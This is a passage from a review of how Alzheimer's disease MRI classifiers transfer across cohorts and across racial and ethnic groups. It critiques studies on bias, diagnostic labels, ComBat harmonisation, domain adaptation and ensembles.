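If the mixed set gave the best results, diversity would be the likely cause. If all three sets did equally well and only the full pooled set did better, the likely cause would be the amount of data. Repeating the experiment with the same age distribution in every set would show whether age was the kind of diversity that mattered. The researchers could test class balance by varying the share of dementia cases while keeping everything else the same.

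New participants would make the test stronger. A consortium led by the University of Southern California is collecting a large new dataset in India, according to *India ENIGMA Initiative for Global Aging and Mental Health Launches New Study* (Sheehan, 2023). Gowda and colleagues' 85 participants came from this project.

### Training on Indian scans as well

The group has also tried including some of the Indian participants in the pooled training data. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Alzheimer’s Disease Detection based on Diffusion MRI* (2025), Chattopadhyay, Joshy and colleagues conclude that training on ADNI and NIMHANS together made their classifier more robust. This doesn't confirm the gain from pooling two American cohorts, because this classifier had already been trained on scans from NIMHANS.

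In the brain-age paper, a small CNN trained on ordinary structural scans from both cohorts had a balanced accuracy of 0.63 at NIMHANS, well below the 0.80 of the DenseNet trained without Indian scans. With diffusion scans, the same kind of CNN reached 0.80 to 0.90. The researchers set aside about a tenth of the data for testing, which would include roughly 9 Indian patients and 12 controls. A score of 0.63 would then have a margin of error of about 0.2, so these results can't show whether adding Indian scans helped or hurt.

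Pretraining on large and varied collections does not always help in a new population. Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues (2026) tested whether four foundation models, networks trained on many scans for general use, could distinguish controls, people with dementia and people with Parkinson's disease among 88 people from a Nigerian clinical dataset (*Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI*). The researchers kept the pretrained networks fixed, and all four did worse than a network trained from scratch for the task. That network was right at most 53.4% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This three-group task is harder than the Indian one, so the results are not directly comparable.

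## Racial and ethnic groups within the United States

American studies that recruit several racial and ethnic groups can separate the effects of scanner and population better than tests in other countries, because every group is scanned on the same machines and diagnosed by the same doctors. Their results seem to conflict. An ADNI-trained measure of atrophy was about equally informative in every group, but classifiers trained on white Americans missed twice as many Black and Hispanic patients as white ones.

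### Networks can recognise race from a scan

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network to distinguish Black from white participants using MRI scans from ADNI, OASIS-3 and a study of healthy adults. The F1 scores were 0.97 to 0.99 for white participants and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants. The ADNI test included only 17 Black participants. If ADNI's Black participants were concentrated at a few sites, the networks may also have relied on differences between scanners to distinguish the groups.

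This ability could lead to biased diagnoses if race and diagnosis are linked in the training data, as they are in ADNI. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* (Ho, Charisis et al., 2026) combined ADNI with a smaller cohort from South Texas. Among the participants it classed as either normal or demented, 46% of white participants but only 17% of Black participants had dementia. A network trained on such data could improve its accuracy by giving Black people lower dementia scores, and it would then miss dementia in more Black patients.

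Achara and colleagues tested whether AD classifiers use race as a shortcut to diagnosis. They trained classifiers on ADNI data in which they had strengthened the link between race and diagnosis, then tested them on data with the link reversed. Performance fell, but less than in the same experiment with sex. ADNI had only 85 Black participants they could use, too few to create a strong imbalance. They also compared the brain regions that gained importance in the biased classifiers with those that a network uses to recognise race. The correlation was 0.32 for one type of network and 0.08 for the other, while the correlations for sex were 0.59 to 0.85. The evidence for a shortcut based on race is therefore still weak.

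### SPARE-AD in four American studies

SPARE-AD is an index that summarizes an MRI scan as one number, which is higher when atrophy is more Alzheimer's-like. *Patterns of Regional Brain Atrophy and Brain Aging* describes a version that uses a linear SVM trained on ADNI data to separate 221 amyloid-positive AD patients from 256 amyloid-negative controls.

*Expanding the Use of Machine Learning ADRD Indices to Diverse Neuroimaging Samples* (Charisis, Brandigampala and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, applied SPARE-AD to 6,700 scans from the Framingham Heart Study (FHS), NACC, the Cardiovascular Health Study (CHS) and the Northern Manhattan Study (NOMAS), after correcting for scanner differences. People whose SPARE-AD probability of early AD was above 50% had about ten times the odds of MCI or dementia (odds ratio 10.4, 95% confidence interval 8.8 to 12.3), after adjustment for age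 and sex. The abstract describes the associations as similar across race and ethnicity.

This is encouraging, but similar odds ratios don't guarantee similar errors. Ignoring the adjustments, the odds ratio for a yes-or-no test is:

odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 76% sensitivity and 76% specificity has an odds ratio of about 10. A test with 50% sensitivity and 91% specificity has about the same odds ratio but misses about twice as many patients. SPARE-AD could therefore have similar odds ratios in two groups while performing like the first test in one group and like the second in the other.

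The ethnic mix in this sample also differs by study. In one analysis of NOMAS, *Race/Ethnic Disparities in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia*, 68% of the 989 participants were Hispanic and 14% were white. The result for Hispanic people may therefore depend heavily on the scanning and diagnostic methods used in NOMAS.

Charisis and colleagues also tested an index that estimates a person's age from the scan. Overall, people with older-looking brains had lower cognitive scores, but the association was not significant in Hispanic participants. It was more consistent across groups among people under 75.

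### Training on one group and testing on another

Ho and colleagues measured the errors directly, using a boosted decision tree classifier and the volumes of 144 brain regions from structural MRI. Their full dataset included 6,584 non-Hispanic white, 1,263 Black and 713 Hispanic white participants. They trained the models on NACC and a related imaging collection, and kept ADNI and the South Texas cohort for external tests.

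The main comparison used harmonised measurements from 142 controls and 142 dementia patients in each group, matched for age and sex. The table gives average results from 100 rounds of training and testing, each with a different split of these 852 people. Some of the figures, including all the false-alarm rates, are calculated from others in the paper.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | Patients missed | False alarms |
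|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 83.1% | 17.9% | 15.9% |
| White | Black | 77.6% | 34.1% | 10.8% |
| White | Hispanic | 76.8% | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| All groups | White | 84.9% | 11.5% | 18.7% |
| All groups | Black | 77.9% | 30.0% | 14.1% |
| All groups | Hispanic | 77.7% | 25.9% | 18.8% |

The model trained on white participants missed about twice as many patients in the Black and Hispanic groups as in the white group, but it also raised fewer false alarms, and its balanced accuracy fell by only about 6 percentage points. Its scores were apparently too low for Black and Hispanic participants, so a lower cut-off for these groups would have detected some of the missed patients.

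The paper reports p-values below 10⁻⁸ for many of the gaps, but these come from repeated splits of the same people, so they have the same weakness as Birkenbihl and colleagues' repeated matching. By a standard approximation, the 16-point gap between Black and white participants in the share of patients missed has a margin of error of about 10 points. The gap in balanced accuracy has a margin of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance.

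Models trained within each group help to explain the losses. A model trained only on Hispanic participants had a balanced accuracy of 83.5% for Hispanic participants, almost 7 points higher than the white-trained model, but only 78.2% for white participants. The loss for Hispanic participants therefore came mainly from applying a model trained on white participants. A model trained only on Black participants reached just 79.7% for Black participants, about 2 points higher than the white-trained model. Most of the loss for Black participants arose because regional volumes separated Black patients from Black controls less well, whichever group the model was trained on.

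Differences in severity probably do not explain why more Black and Hispanic patients were missed. In the full NACC sample, these patients averaged about 18 on the MMSE, compared with 21 for white patients. If they were more severely ill, they should have been easier to detect. But some of the difference in scores may reflect schooling, since Hispanic patients averaged 11.8 years of education and white patients 15.7.

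### Adjusting the model with a few labelled cases

Ho and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps with a method they call RegAlign, which uses a small number of diagnosed people from the target group. During training, the model minimises a total with three parts:

total = source error + τ × target error + λ × mismatch

The source error gives extra weight to people who are hard to classify, and the target error gives extra weight to missed patients. The mismatch is the sum of two squared differences between the groups' average predicted probabilities, one for patients and one for controls. The numbers τ and λ set how much the target error and the mismatch count.

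RegAlign reduced the share of patients missed by the model trained on white participants from 34.1% to 20.2% for Black patients and from 35.7% to 17.6% for Hispanic patients. False alarms rose from about 11% to 18% in both groups, so part of the reduction in missed patients came from accepting more false alarms. Balanced accuracy still rose to 81.1% for Black participants and 82.2% for Hispanic participants. When the researchers trained on all groups, RegAlign raised balanced accuracy to 86.4% and 87.8%, slightly above the figure for white participants.

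Those are large gains, but the comparison left out the simplest method, a separate cut-off for each group. The main article also doesn't include the number of diagnosed people RegAlign needs, which a hospital would have to know before using it.

Ho and colleagues suggest that biological differences between populations affect both how the disease appears and what the models learn, but their maps of influential regions are weak evidence for this. *Addressing AI Bias in MRI‐Based Dementia Classification Among Hispanic Individuals* (Ho, Charisis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis of unharmonised scans, reported that the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, contributed to predictions for Hispanic participants. In the later matched and harmonised data, however, the Hispanic-trained model relied mainly on the familiar regions in and around the temporal lobe.

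In an earlier study, *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) used a large collection of studies in which 70.6% of participants were European American and 8.8% African American. A carefully tuned combination of models had an AUC of 0.935 for AD from imaging features, with no significant difference between racial groups. This can't be attributed to the careful training, because their untuned network also showed no significant racial difference in AUC, although it did for sex and age. They compared results from just five held-out sets at a strict significance level, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. AUC also doesn't show whether scores are too low throughout one group. On other fairness measures, which depend on a cut-off, the tuned models had smaller disparities than the untuned network.

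### Does the same atrophy go with the same rating?

If the relation between atrophy and diagnosis differs between groups, there is concept shift, and correcting the scans won't remove it. Wisch, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Sectional Comparison of Structural MRI Markers of Impairment in a Diverse Cohort*, tested for this in HABS-HD, the Texas study that recruits from the community. They selected 629 Mexican American, 629 Black and 629 non-Hispanic white participants with identical distributions of the Clinical Dementia Rating, which removed label shift. In each group, 455 people scored 0, 147 scored 0.5 and 27 scored 1 or 2.

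The study estimated how the odds of a worse rating changed with each standard deviation of each MRI measure, adjusted for age and scanner. The coefficients imply that a hippocampus one standard deviation smaller multiplied the odds by 2.2 in white participants, 1.7 in Black participants and 1.2 in Mexican Americans. Both other groups differed significantly from Mexican Americans. A classifier that weights the hippocampus according to data from white participants would therefore give it too much weight for Mexican Americans.

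The researchers recommend a different measure, the average thickness of the cortex in a few temporal regions affected by AD. It predicted the rating best overall, and its relation to the rating did not differ significantly between groups. They conclude that it generalises better, but the evidence is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The published difference in this relation between Black and Mexican American participants is −0.184, which lies outside its confidence interval of −0.122 to 0.489. The minus sign is probably a mistake. With a plus sign, one standard deviation of thinning would multiply the odds by 1.8 in white participants, 1.5 in Mexican Americans and 1.2 in Black participants. The weaker relation among Black participants would fit the researchers' finding that thickness did not differ significantly between ratings in that group.

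Even in this study, scanner and group are partly confounded. All the Black participants were scanned on a newer Siemens model, while most of the others were scanned on an older one. A constant difference between the scanners would not change how strongly atrophy is related to the rating within a group, but a difference in precision could. The researchers could check this by repeating the analysis with only the scans from the newer model, which they used for 201 Mexican American and 244 white participants. The comparison between Mexican American and white participants is more reliable because both groups were scanned on both models.

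Causes of impairment other than AD might explain the weaker relation. *Population intervention models of racial ethnic disparities in cognitive outcomes* reports that 35% of Hispanic, 26% of Black and 14% of white participants in HABS-HD had diabetes. High blood pressure was most common in Black participants, at 79%. Vascular disease can impair thinking without shrinking the hippocampus as much as AD does. The white participants were also more than five years older, and AD is a more likely cause of impairment at older ages.

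### A Florida model tested on ADNI4

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for the prediction of amyloid PET positivity using plasma biomarkers*, trained a model on 170 people from the 1Florida Alzheimer's research centre and tested it on 129 from ADNI4, the phase of ADNI that aims to recruit more people from underrepresented groups. The model predicts whether an expert would read an amyloid scan as positive, rather than predicting a diagnosis. It relies mainly on proteins in the blood, with smaller contributions from MMSE scores, APOE ε4 status and MRI.

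The model's AUC was 0.891 in cross-validation on the Florida data and 0.636 in ADNI4. It classified about 63% of the ADNI4 participants correctly, while labeling everyone negative would have classified 64% correctly.

About 48% of the Florida participants were Hispanic white and 3% were Black, compared with 13% and 25% in ADNI4. But the laboratories had also used different blood tests, which give values on different scales. The average level of Aβ42, a form of amyloid, was 8.6 picograms per millilitre in Florida and 27.3 in ADNI4, which is more than seven standard deviations above the Florida mean. Because low Aβ42 in the blood is a sign of amyloid in the brain, these high values led the model to classify nearly everyone in ADNI4 as negative.

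Liang and colleagues obtained the AUC of 0.636 only after standardising each cohort separately. This removes a difference in laboratory scale without requiring any diagnoses, but it also removes real differences between cohorts. Two-thirds of the ADNI4 participants were cognitively normal, compared with one-third in Florida, so the ADNI4 group's average tau level should probably have been lower.

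A model trained and tested within ADNI4 did even worse, with a mean AUC of 0.545, so transfer from Florida can't be the main problem. ADNI4 had few people with clear symptoms and only 46 positive scans, which made training difficult. But one of the blood proteins, p-tau217, usually agrees well with amyloid scans, so a result this close to chance may reflect a problem with the data or their processing. The result is weak evidence of how well the model works in different ethnic groups.

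### Bias in the diagnoses

Apart from the Florida test, these comparisons treat the clinical diagnosis as correct. If doctors diagnose one group less accurately, a classifier will appear to work worse for that group even if it detects the disease equally well in every group.

Kiselica and colleagues looked for such a bias in NACC, using a sample that included 491 Black and 2,818 white participants. Among those with an interview-based diagnosis of MCI, 71.6% of white participants and 57.9% of Black participants also met criteria based on test scores. The researchers suggest that doctors may overdiagnose MCI in Black people, underdiagnose it in white people, or both. *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Automated Research Reproducibility* (2025) reprints the study's abstract.

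If a classifier flagged 80% of people who meet the test-based criteria and 20% of those who don't, regardless of race, its sensitivity measured against the interview diagnoses would be 63% for white participants (0.716 × 0.8 + 0.284 × 0.2) and 55% for Black participants. If the test-based criteria are correct, this 8-point gap would come entirely from errors in the interview diagnoses. Biased diagnoses probably explain less of the gaps that Ho and colleagues found, because those gaps concern dementia, which is easier to diagnose than MCI.

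Test scores can be biased too, because they depend on schooling and on the language of the test. A third of the Mexican Americans in Wisch and colleagues' sample had never attended high school, compared with fewer than 1% of the other participants. Such bias can also affect who enters a study. *Cognitive screening biases in a secondary prevention Alzheimer's disease clinical trial* (Sai, Grill and colleagues, 2026) examined this concern among 6,669 people screened for a prevention trial and noted that the screening tests may be biased against ethnic and racial minorities.

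The Clinical Dementia Rating may avoid much of this problem because its interviewers ask whether the person has changed. Wisch and colleagues checked the ratings against scores on five cognitive tests, adjusted for education. Scores did not differ significantly between groups among people rated as impaired, but among those rated as normal, Black participants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the others. The interviewers may have overlooked mild impairment in some Black participants, or the tests may have underestimated their abilities. The comparison can't show which, because both the ratings and the tests may be biased.

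Biomarker labels do not depend on language or schooling, but they indicate amyloid rather than dementia. Bolton and colleagues found that amyloid is less common in Black and Latinx patients with cognitive impairment, so a classifier that detected dementia perfectly would appear to produce more false positives in these groups if researchers judged it against amyloid scans. The labels also divide a continuous amount of amyloid into positive and negative. In Florida, an expert read one scan as negative although its measured amyloid was above the usual threshold for a positive result.

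The biomarkers may also progress differently across groups. *Researching diverse populations might necessitate identifying new biomarkers*, a news article from UNTHSC, the university that runs HABS-HD, describes an analysis of amyloid, tau and brain atrophy in 2,766 participants. The three followed the expected pattern in white participants, progressing at different rates, but in Black and Hispanic participants all three were detectable at the same time and progressed at about the same rate. The expected pattern came mostly from ADNI and a Minnesota study whose participants were 97% white.

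HABS-HD labels participants by both clinical rating and amyloid scan, so researchers could run an unchanged ADNI-trained classifier on its scans and count each group's errors against each label separately. If the classifier missed a larger share of Black patients than white patients overall, but equal shares of those with amyloid, the likely causes would be misdiagnosis or diseases other than AD. If it also missed a larger share of the Black patients with amyloid, the classifier would be the more likely problem, provided the Black and white patients were equally ill and were scanned on the same machine.

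## Methods that reduce the loss: harmonisation, adaptation and training for unseen cohorts

A hospital has several options when an ADNI-trained classifier performs poorly on its patients. Earlier tests used three simple ones: scaling each PET scan separately in Argentina, moving the cut-off in Beijing, and pooling two American cohorts for the test in India. More complex methods differ mainly in what they require from the target cohort.

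| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the target cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation (ComBat) | The measurements | Scans, ages and sexes, sometimes diagnoses |
| Instance weighting, fine-tuning | The model | Scans with some diagnoses |
| Auxiliary tasks | The model | Scans with ages or sexes |
| Adversarial alignment | The model | Scans alone |
| Ensembles, augmentation | The model | Nothing |

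Methods that use some target data to adjust the model are called domain adaptation. Domain generalisation uses none.

### Correcting the measurements with ComBat

ComBat corrects a table of brain measurements for differences between sites. Statisticians first developed it for data on gene activity. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2021), in *Embracing the Disharmony in Medical Imaging*, describe it as a linear model that adjusts each site's location and scale while preserving covariates such as age and sex. For each measurement, the model is:

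measurement = overall average + covariate effects + site shift + site scale × personal deviation

The correction has three steps:

1. Fit the model to the data from all sites, which gives the covariate effects and a shift and scale for each site.
2. Pull each shift and scale part of the way towards the values typical of that site's other measurements, because estimates from a small site are unreliable.
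3. For each person, subtract the site shift, divide what remains of the deviation by the site scale, and add back the average and the covariate effects.

Suppose a 75-year-old woman's hippocampus measures 2.9 cm³ at a new hospital, and the model predicts 3.2 cm³ for her age and sex. The hospital's shift is −0.2 cm³ and its scale is 1.25. Her measurement is 0.3 cm³ below the prediction. ComBat removes the 0.2 cm³ attributed to the site and divides the remaining 0.1 cm³ by 1.25. This leaves her 0.08 cm³ below the prediction, so her harmonised volume is 3.12 cm³.

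ComBat preserves only the cohort differences explained by the covariates that researchers enter. If patients' hippocampi are on average 0.8 cm³ smaller than controls', and patients make up 40% of the source cohort and 60% of the target, the target's average volume will be 0.16 cm³ lower even with identical scanners. Unless diagnosis is a covariate, ComBat treats this gap as a site effect and removes it, which makes everyone in the target cohort look healthier than they are.

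Entering the diagnosis as a covariate solves that problem but causes leakage, meaning that information about the test participants reaches the model before the test. Suppose the average patient's hippocampus measures 2.6 cm³, the average control's measures 3.4, and the classifier's cut-off is 3.0. At a noisy site with no shift and a scale of 2, one patient's hippocampus measures 3.2, which the classifier would classify as healthy. ComBat, given the diagnosis, halves the patient's distance from the patient average and returns 2.9. The classifier now identifies the patient correctly, but only because ComBat used the diagnosis to correct the measurement. Leakage may also have improved the results of De Vos and colleagues' Dutch test.

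Leakage can occur even when no diagnoses are used. Huang and colleagues warn against preprocessing with statistics from the full dataset, which includes the test participants. It would be safer to estimate the new site's shift and scale from healthy local volunteers outside the test set, then apply those fixed values to everyone else. Using only healthy volunteers would also prevent differences between cohorts in the share of patients from distorting the correction.

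It would not solve the problem of a site whose participants all belong to one ethnic group. In the earlier example of a Japanese cohort with its own scanner, ComBat would remove the whole 0.3 cm³ difference in hippocampal volume, whether it came from the population or the scanner. Adding ethnicity as a covariate does not help, because the ethnicity column would be identical to the site column, and no calculation could separate their effects.

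Whether this harms a classifier depends on why the populations differ. If healthy Japanese participants simply have smaller hippocampi, removing the difference prevents false alarms. If the hippocampi are smaller because more of these people have undiagnosed disease, the correction hides the atrophy that the classifier should detect. ComBat makes the same adjustment in both cases. To choose correctly, researchers need at least one site that has scanned both groups.

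Other methods harmonise the images themselves. Huang and colleagues describe a study by Sinha and colleagues that translated MRI scans between the styles of ADNI, AIBL and OASIS using a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Accuracy for AD in the target cohort rose by about 8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues caution that such translation may not preserve differences due to age, ethnicity or disease when the two cohorts have different populations. For example, a network trained to produce ADNI-style scans could make a Korean participant's brain look more like an ADNI brain in ways unrelated to the scanner. ComBat carries the same risk, but the problem is harder to see with image translation.

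### Giving some source participants more weight

If a hospital has diagnoses for some of its own patients, a classifier can learn from them directly. Wachinger and Reuter, in *Domain Adaptation for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnostics* (2016), compared several ways of doing this, with 751 ADNI participants as the source and 215 AIBL participants as the target. Their regression model used the volume, thickness and shape of brain structures to classify people as CN, MCI or AD. A penalty on its coefficients limited how many measurements it could use.

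Their own method, instance weighting, reweights the source cohort to resemble the target, as in the earlier age example, but does so during training. The weight of a person with characteristics x and diagnosis y is:

w = p_target(x, y) / p_source(x, y)

A small sample cannot show how common each combination of characteristics is, so Wachinger and Reuter treated diagnosis, age, sex and the number of APOE ε4 copies as independent and multiplied their separate ratios. The table gives two example weights, calculated from the full cohorts' published counts without age.

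| | Healthy woman, no ε4 copy | Man with MCI, one ε4 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, AIBL / ADNI | 66.0% / 28.4% = 2.33 | 18.1% / 48.5% = 0.37 |
| Sex | 47.0% / 41.8% = 1.12 | 53.0% / 58.2% = 0.91 |
| ε4 copies | 49.8% / 51.0% = 0.98 | 41.9% / 38.2% = 1.10 |
| Weight | 2.55 | 0.37 |

During training, the classifier's error on each ADNI participant is multiplied by that person's weight, and AIBL participants have a weight of 1.

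The researchers drew up to 30% of the AIBL participants at random for training, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times for each sample size. Training on ADNI alone gave the lowest accuracy. Adding the AIBL sample to ADNI raised accuracy by about 5 points when the sample was small and about 10 when it was 30% of AIBL. Training on the AIBL sample alone was more accurate than merging at every sample size, even with 5% of the cohort (about 11 people). Instance weighting was the most accurate, and its advantage was largest with the smallest samples. Training on AIBL alone did about as well as instance weighting once about 60% of AIBL was available.

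Training on 11 Australians gave higher accuracy than training on those 11 plus 751 North Americans, which may be because the two cohorts had different proportions of healthy people. About two-thirds of AIBL participants were healthy, compared with 28% of ADNI's, so a model that labelled everyone healthy would be right 66% of the time in AIBL. A model trained on the 11 Australians, about seven of them healthy, can score well mainly by labelling more people healthy. Diagnosis also has the largest effect on the weights in the table. Wachinger and Reuter compared the strategies by accuracy alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from correcting label shift and how much from recognising the disease better. Balanced accuracy would have helped to separate the two.

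Weighting also depends on overlap between the cohorts. If a hospital whose patients are all Asian weighted ADNI participants by race, the roughly 2.6% who are Asian would each get a weight of about 38 and everyone else a weight of zero. The classifier would then learn from about 65 people. Wachinger and Reuter do not use the images to calculate their weights, so the weights cannot correct for a scanner that makes every brain look smaller.

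A simpler version gives everyone in the target sample the same extra weight. Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, trained models to minimise

(1 − α) × average source error + α × average target error

using 10% of the target group's data. Their Alzheimer's data included about 1,540 white and 225 Black participants. If white participants are the source, 10% of the Black group is about 22 people, and simply merging the two groups amounts to an α of 1.4%. With an α of 10%, each of those 22 people counts about eight times as much as a white participant. The researchers chose α by cross-validation.

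In some cases this worked better than having all the local data. A model trained on people aged 70 to 75 and adapted to those aged 65 to 70 reached an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.924 for a model trained only on the younger group. The results for race were less clear. The researchers list eight target groups for which the extra data gave a significant improvement, including Asian participants but not Black participants. The dataset included only about 28 Asian participants, so the adaptation sample was about three people, and the result needs repeating in a larger group.

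### Fine-tuning, with or without diagnoses

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and continues training on target data. With few target participants, the model can soon forget what it learned from the source, so the 2021 framework by Wang and colleagues adds a penalty for moving too far. If θ stands for the model's parameters and θ₀ for their values before fine-tuning, training minimises:

average error on target participants + (α/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

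The second term is α/2 times the sum of the squared changes in the parameters. A large α keeps the model close to the original, which suits a small target sample.

The researchers used fine-tuning to adapt a network to groups within a single study. At the Penn Memory Center in Philadelphia, accuracy rose from 95.4% to 98.2% for Black participants and from 90.2% to 97.9% for white participants. For Black participants, that is about three more people classified correctly. The larger gain for white participants is odd, because they made up 77% of the study and the original network had already learned mainly from them. Further training might have improved accuracy regardless of race. It is also unclear from the description whether some of the people used to test the fine-tuned networks were in the original network's training data, which would inflate the results.

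The second part of the framework is for hospitals that have no diagnoses. It uses an auxiliary task, which means predicting something the hospital already knows about everyone, such as their age:

1. On the source cohort, train a network with a shared part that extracts features from the scan and two branches that use these features, one to predict the diagnosis and the other to predict age.
2. On the target cohort, continue training the shared part and the age branch, with a penalty for changing the shared part too much.
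3. Freeze the shared part and retrain the diagnosis branch on the source cohort, so that it learns to use the altered features.
4. Apply the shared part and the diagnosis branch to the target cohort.

The idea is that features which predict age from a new scanner's images will also help detect disease in them. The table shows accuracy for separating AD patients from controls. The SVM used regional brain volumes and was not adapted.

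| Trained on | Tested on | Network, unadapted | Network, adapted with age | Network trained on target | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-1 | ADNI-2 | 86.2% | 89.7% | 90.9% | 83.5% |
| ADNI-1 | Penn | 78.8% | 89.3% | 92.1% | 81.7% |
| ADNI-2 | ADNI-1 | 82.9% | 84.8% | 84.6% | 79.7% |
| ADNI-2 | Penn | 79.5% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.5% |
| Penn | ADNI-1 | 58.5% | 76.2% | 84.6% | 78.9% |
| Penn | ADNI-2 | 53.5% | 80.9% | 90.9% | 69.8% |

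Adaptation helped in all six cases. It recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost when a model was moved from ADNI-1 to Penn. Predicting sex instead of age helped less in most cases.

However, the largest gains came in networks that had failed almost completely before adaptation. The unadapted Penn network was right 53.5% of the time in ADNI-2, where calling everyone healthy would have been right 64% of the time. In ADNI-1, the SVM did better without adaptation than the Penn network did with it. The researchers also examined how their settings affected accuracy in the target cohort. This requires diagnoses from that cohort, which the method is supposed to do without, so a hospital that lacked them could not check its settings this way.

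Penn's participants were about 76% white and 20% Black, while ADNI-1's were 92% white. But Penn's participants also ranged in age from 23 to 95, and the results are not broken down by race, so an age task might have helped mainly with the difference in age.

Age has a drawback as an auxiliary task because AD makes a brain look older than it is. If many people in the target cohort are patients, a network trained to predict their true ages may learn to discount the atrophy caused by the disease. Retraining the diagnosis branch can compensate only if the features still contain information about that atrophy. Using only people known to be healthy for step 2 would reduce the risk, but then the hospital would need diagnoses after all.

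### Making the cohorts indistinguishable

Adversarial alignment requires only scans from the target cohort. Ganin and colleagues, whose paper also describes the proxy A-distance, built a network with a shared part that extracts features and two branches. One branch predicts the diagnosis and trains on the source cohort. The other sees scans from both cohorts and tries to tell which cohort each scan came from. The shared part and the diagnosis branch minimise:

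diagnosis error in the source − λ × cohort branch's error

The minus sign makes the method adversarial. Training adjusts the cohort branch to reduce its error in identifying the cohort, and adjusts the shared part to produce features that increase that error. If training succeeds, the features are still useful for diagnosis but no longer reveal the cohort. The weight λ sets how much removing cohort information counts.

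That works well if the cohorts differ only in their scanners. It fails if one cohort has a higher proportion of patients, because the signs of disease then also help to identify the cohort. In the data used by Wang and colleagues in 2021, 52% of ADNI-1 participants had AD, compared with 15% of AIBL participants. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both cohorts, any classifier that uses them will label the same proportion of each cohort as patients. A classifier that is perfect in ADNI-1 will therefore label 52% of AIBL participants as patients, although only 15% are. At least 36% of AIBL participants would get the wrong label, regardless of scan quality.

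The same arithmetic applies to ethnic groups. In the American data that Ho and colleagues assembled from ADNI and South Texas, 46% of white participants and 17% of Black participants had dementia. If the two groups were perfectly aligned and a classifier diagnosed every white participant correctly, it would misclassify at least 29% of the Black participants. A researcher who removed all information about race from the features to make a classifier fairer could produce this result by accident.

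Real alignment is never perfect, so the damage is usually smaller, but the benefits can be small too. Wang and colleagues also tried Ganin and colleagues' method in the six transfers in the table above. From ADNI-1 to Penn, accuracy was 78.8% without adaptation, 79.2% with this method and 76.4% with a related adversarial method. The two methods improved the Penn network's accuracy in ADNI-2 by 10 points and 1 point respectively, but it remained far less accurate than the version adapted with age. The shares of patients in ADNI-1 and Penn differed by only 8 points, so that difference alone probably doesn't explain the poor results. Wang and colleagues found adversarial training unstable on brain scans and spent considerable time searching for settings that worked at all. They also developed the competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

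Some methods minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the cohorts' features instead of training a cohort branch. Huang and colleagues consider these easier to train, but the methods have the same weakness if the cohorts contain different proportions of patients. Aligning patients with patients and controls with controls, as Ho and colleagues' RegAlign does with its predicted probabilities, addresses this but requires diagnoses for the target cohort. Researchers without diagnoses can use the classifier to label the target scans, then train it further on the most confident labels. But if a new scanner makes healthy brains look shrunken, many of those labels will be wrong, and further training will reinforce the mistake.

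### Better training without any target data

Many hospitals cannot retrain a model, so they need one that works on their patients without retraining. A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues suggests that careful ordinary training may achieve this better than methods designed specifically for new cohorts. For Alzheimer's disease, they used data from 2,095 people in ADNI, AIBL, OASIS and the Penn study. They trained models on one group and tested them on another, defining the groups by sex, age, race or cohort.

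Their best models were ensembles, which combine the outputs of many smaller models. These included neural networks and several kinds of random forest, which are collections of decision trees. The researchers combined them in three ways:

- Bagging trains copies of a model on different random samples of the data and averages their outputs.
- Boosting adds models one at a time, as in Birkenbihl and colleagues' risk model.
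- Stacking trains a further model to decide how much to rely on each of the others.

The ensembles had higher AUCs than a single neural network in every group. For example, when trained on men and tested on women, the ensemble reached 0.957 and the network 0.928. The ensemble even did better than a network trained on women, which reached 0.942. The researchers report that the ensembles clearly outperformed existing domain-generalisation techniques.

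In the most extreme comparison, which involved race, the network trained on Asian participants had an AUC of 0.365 for white participants, so it ranked patients below controls more often than above them. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.793. Both models had learned from fewer than 30 people, so the finding reflects sample size more than race. It suggests that averaging many models can prevent such a failure when training data are scarce.

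The ensembles' AUCs also tended to fall outside the group they were trained on. These results do not apply directly to classifiers that read whole scans, because the ensembles used tables of brain measurements, genetic data and cognitive scores, and decision trees often do well on tables. The cognitive scores also partly determine the diagnosis, so an ensemble that keeps an AUC above 0.9 in a new group may be relying on memory tests.

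Wang and colleagues also argue that methods that seek features common to all cohorts may work less well than hoped, because the usefulness of those features is limited by the cohort in which they are least informative. If the hippocampus is a good guide to impairment in white Americans but a poor one in Mexican Americans, as Wisch and colleagues' data suggest, a model restricted to features that work equally well in both groups loses some accuracy for white participants.

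### Training on one cohort for three others

Batool, Lteif and their colleagues have developed two methods for networks that take whole MRI scans as input. They trained the networks on the same 4,647 NACC participants for both methods and tested them on the same 3,126 people: 1,821 from ADNI, 661 from AIBL and 644 from OASIS-3. Both methods alter the training data to make them more varied than the original NACC data.

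In *Morphology-driven single-domain generalization for cross-cohort Alzheimer's disease detection using 3D MRIs*, Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2025) alter the shapes in the scans with two image-processing operations, erosion and dilation. Erosion gives each voxel the darkest value among it and its neighbours, and dilation gives it the brightest. In a row of voxels, erosion narrows a bright strip three voxels wide to one voxel, and dilation widens it to five. On the usual type of MRI scan, tissue is brighter than the surrounding fluid, so erosion resembles atrophy.

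The network applies a smooth version of erosion to scans from people with AD and of dilation to the rest, over blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. Training adjusts the weight given to each neighbouring voxel. Contrastive learning then trains the network to produce similar internal representations for scans with the same diagnosis, altered or not, and different ones for scans with different diagnoses. The network does not alter new patients' scans.

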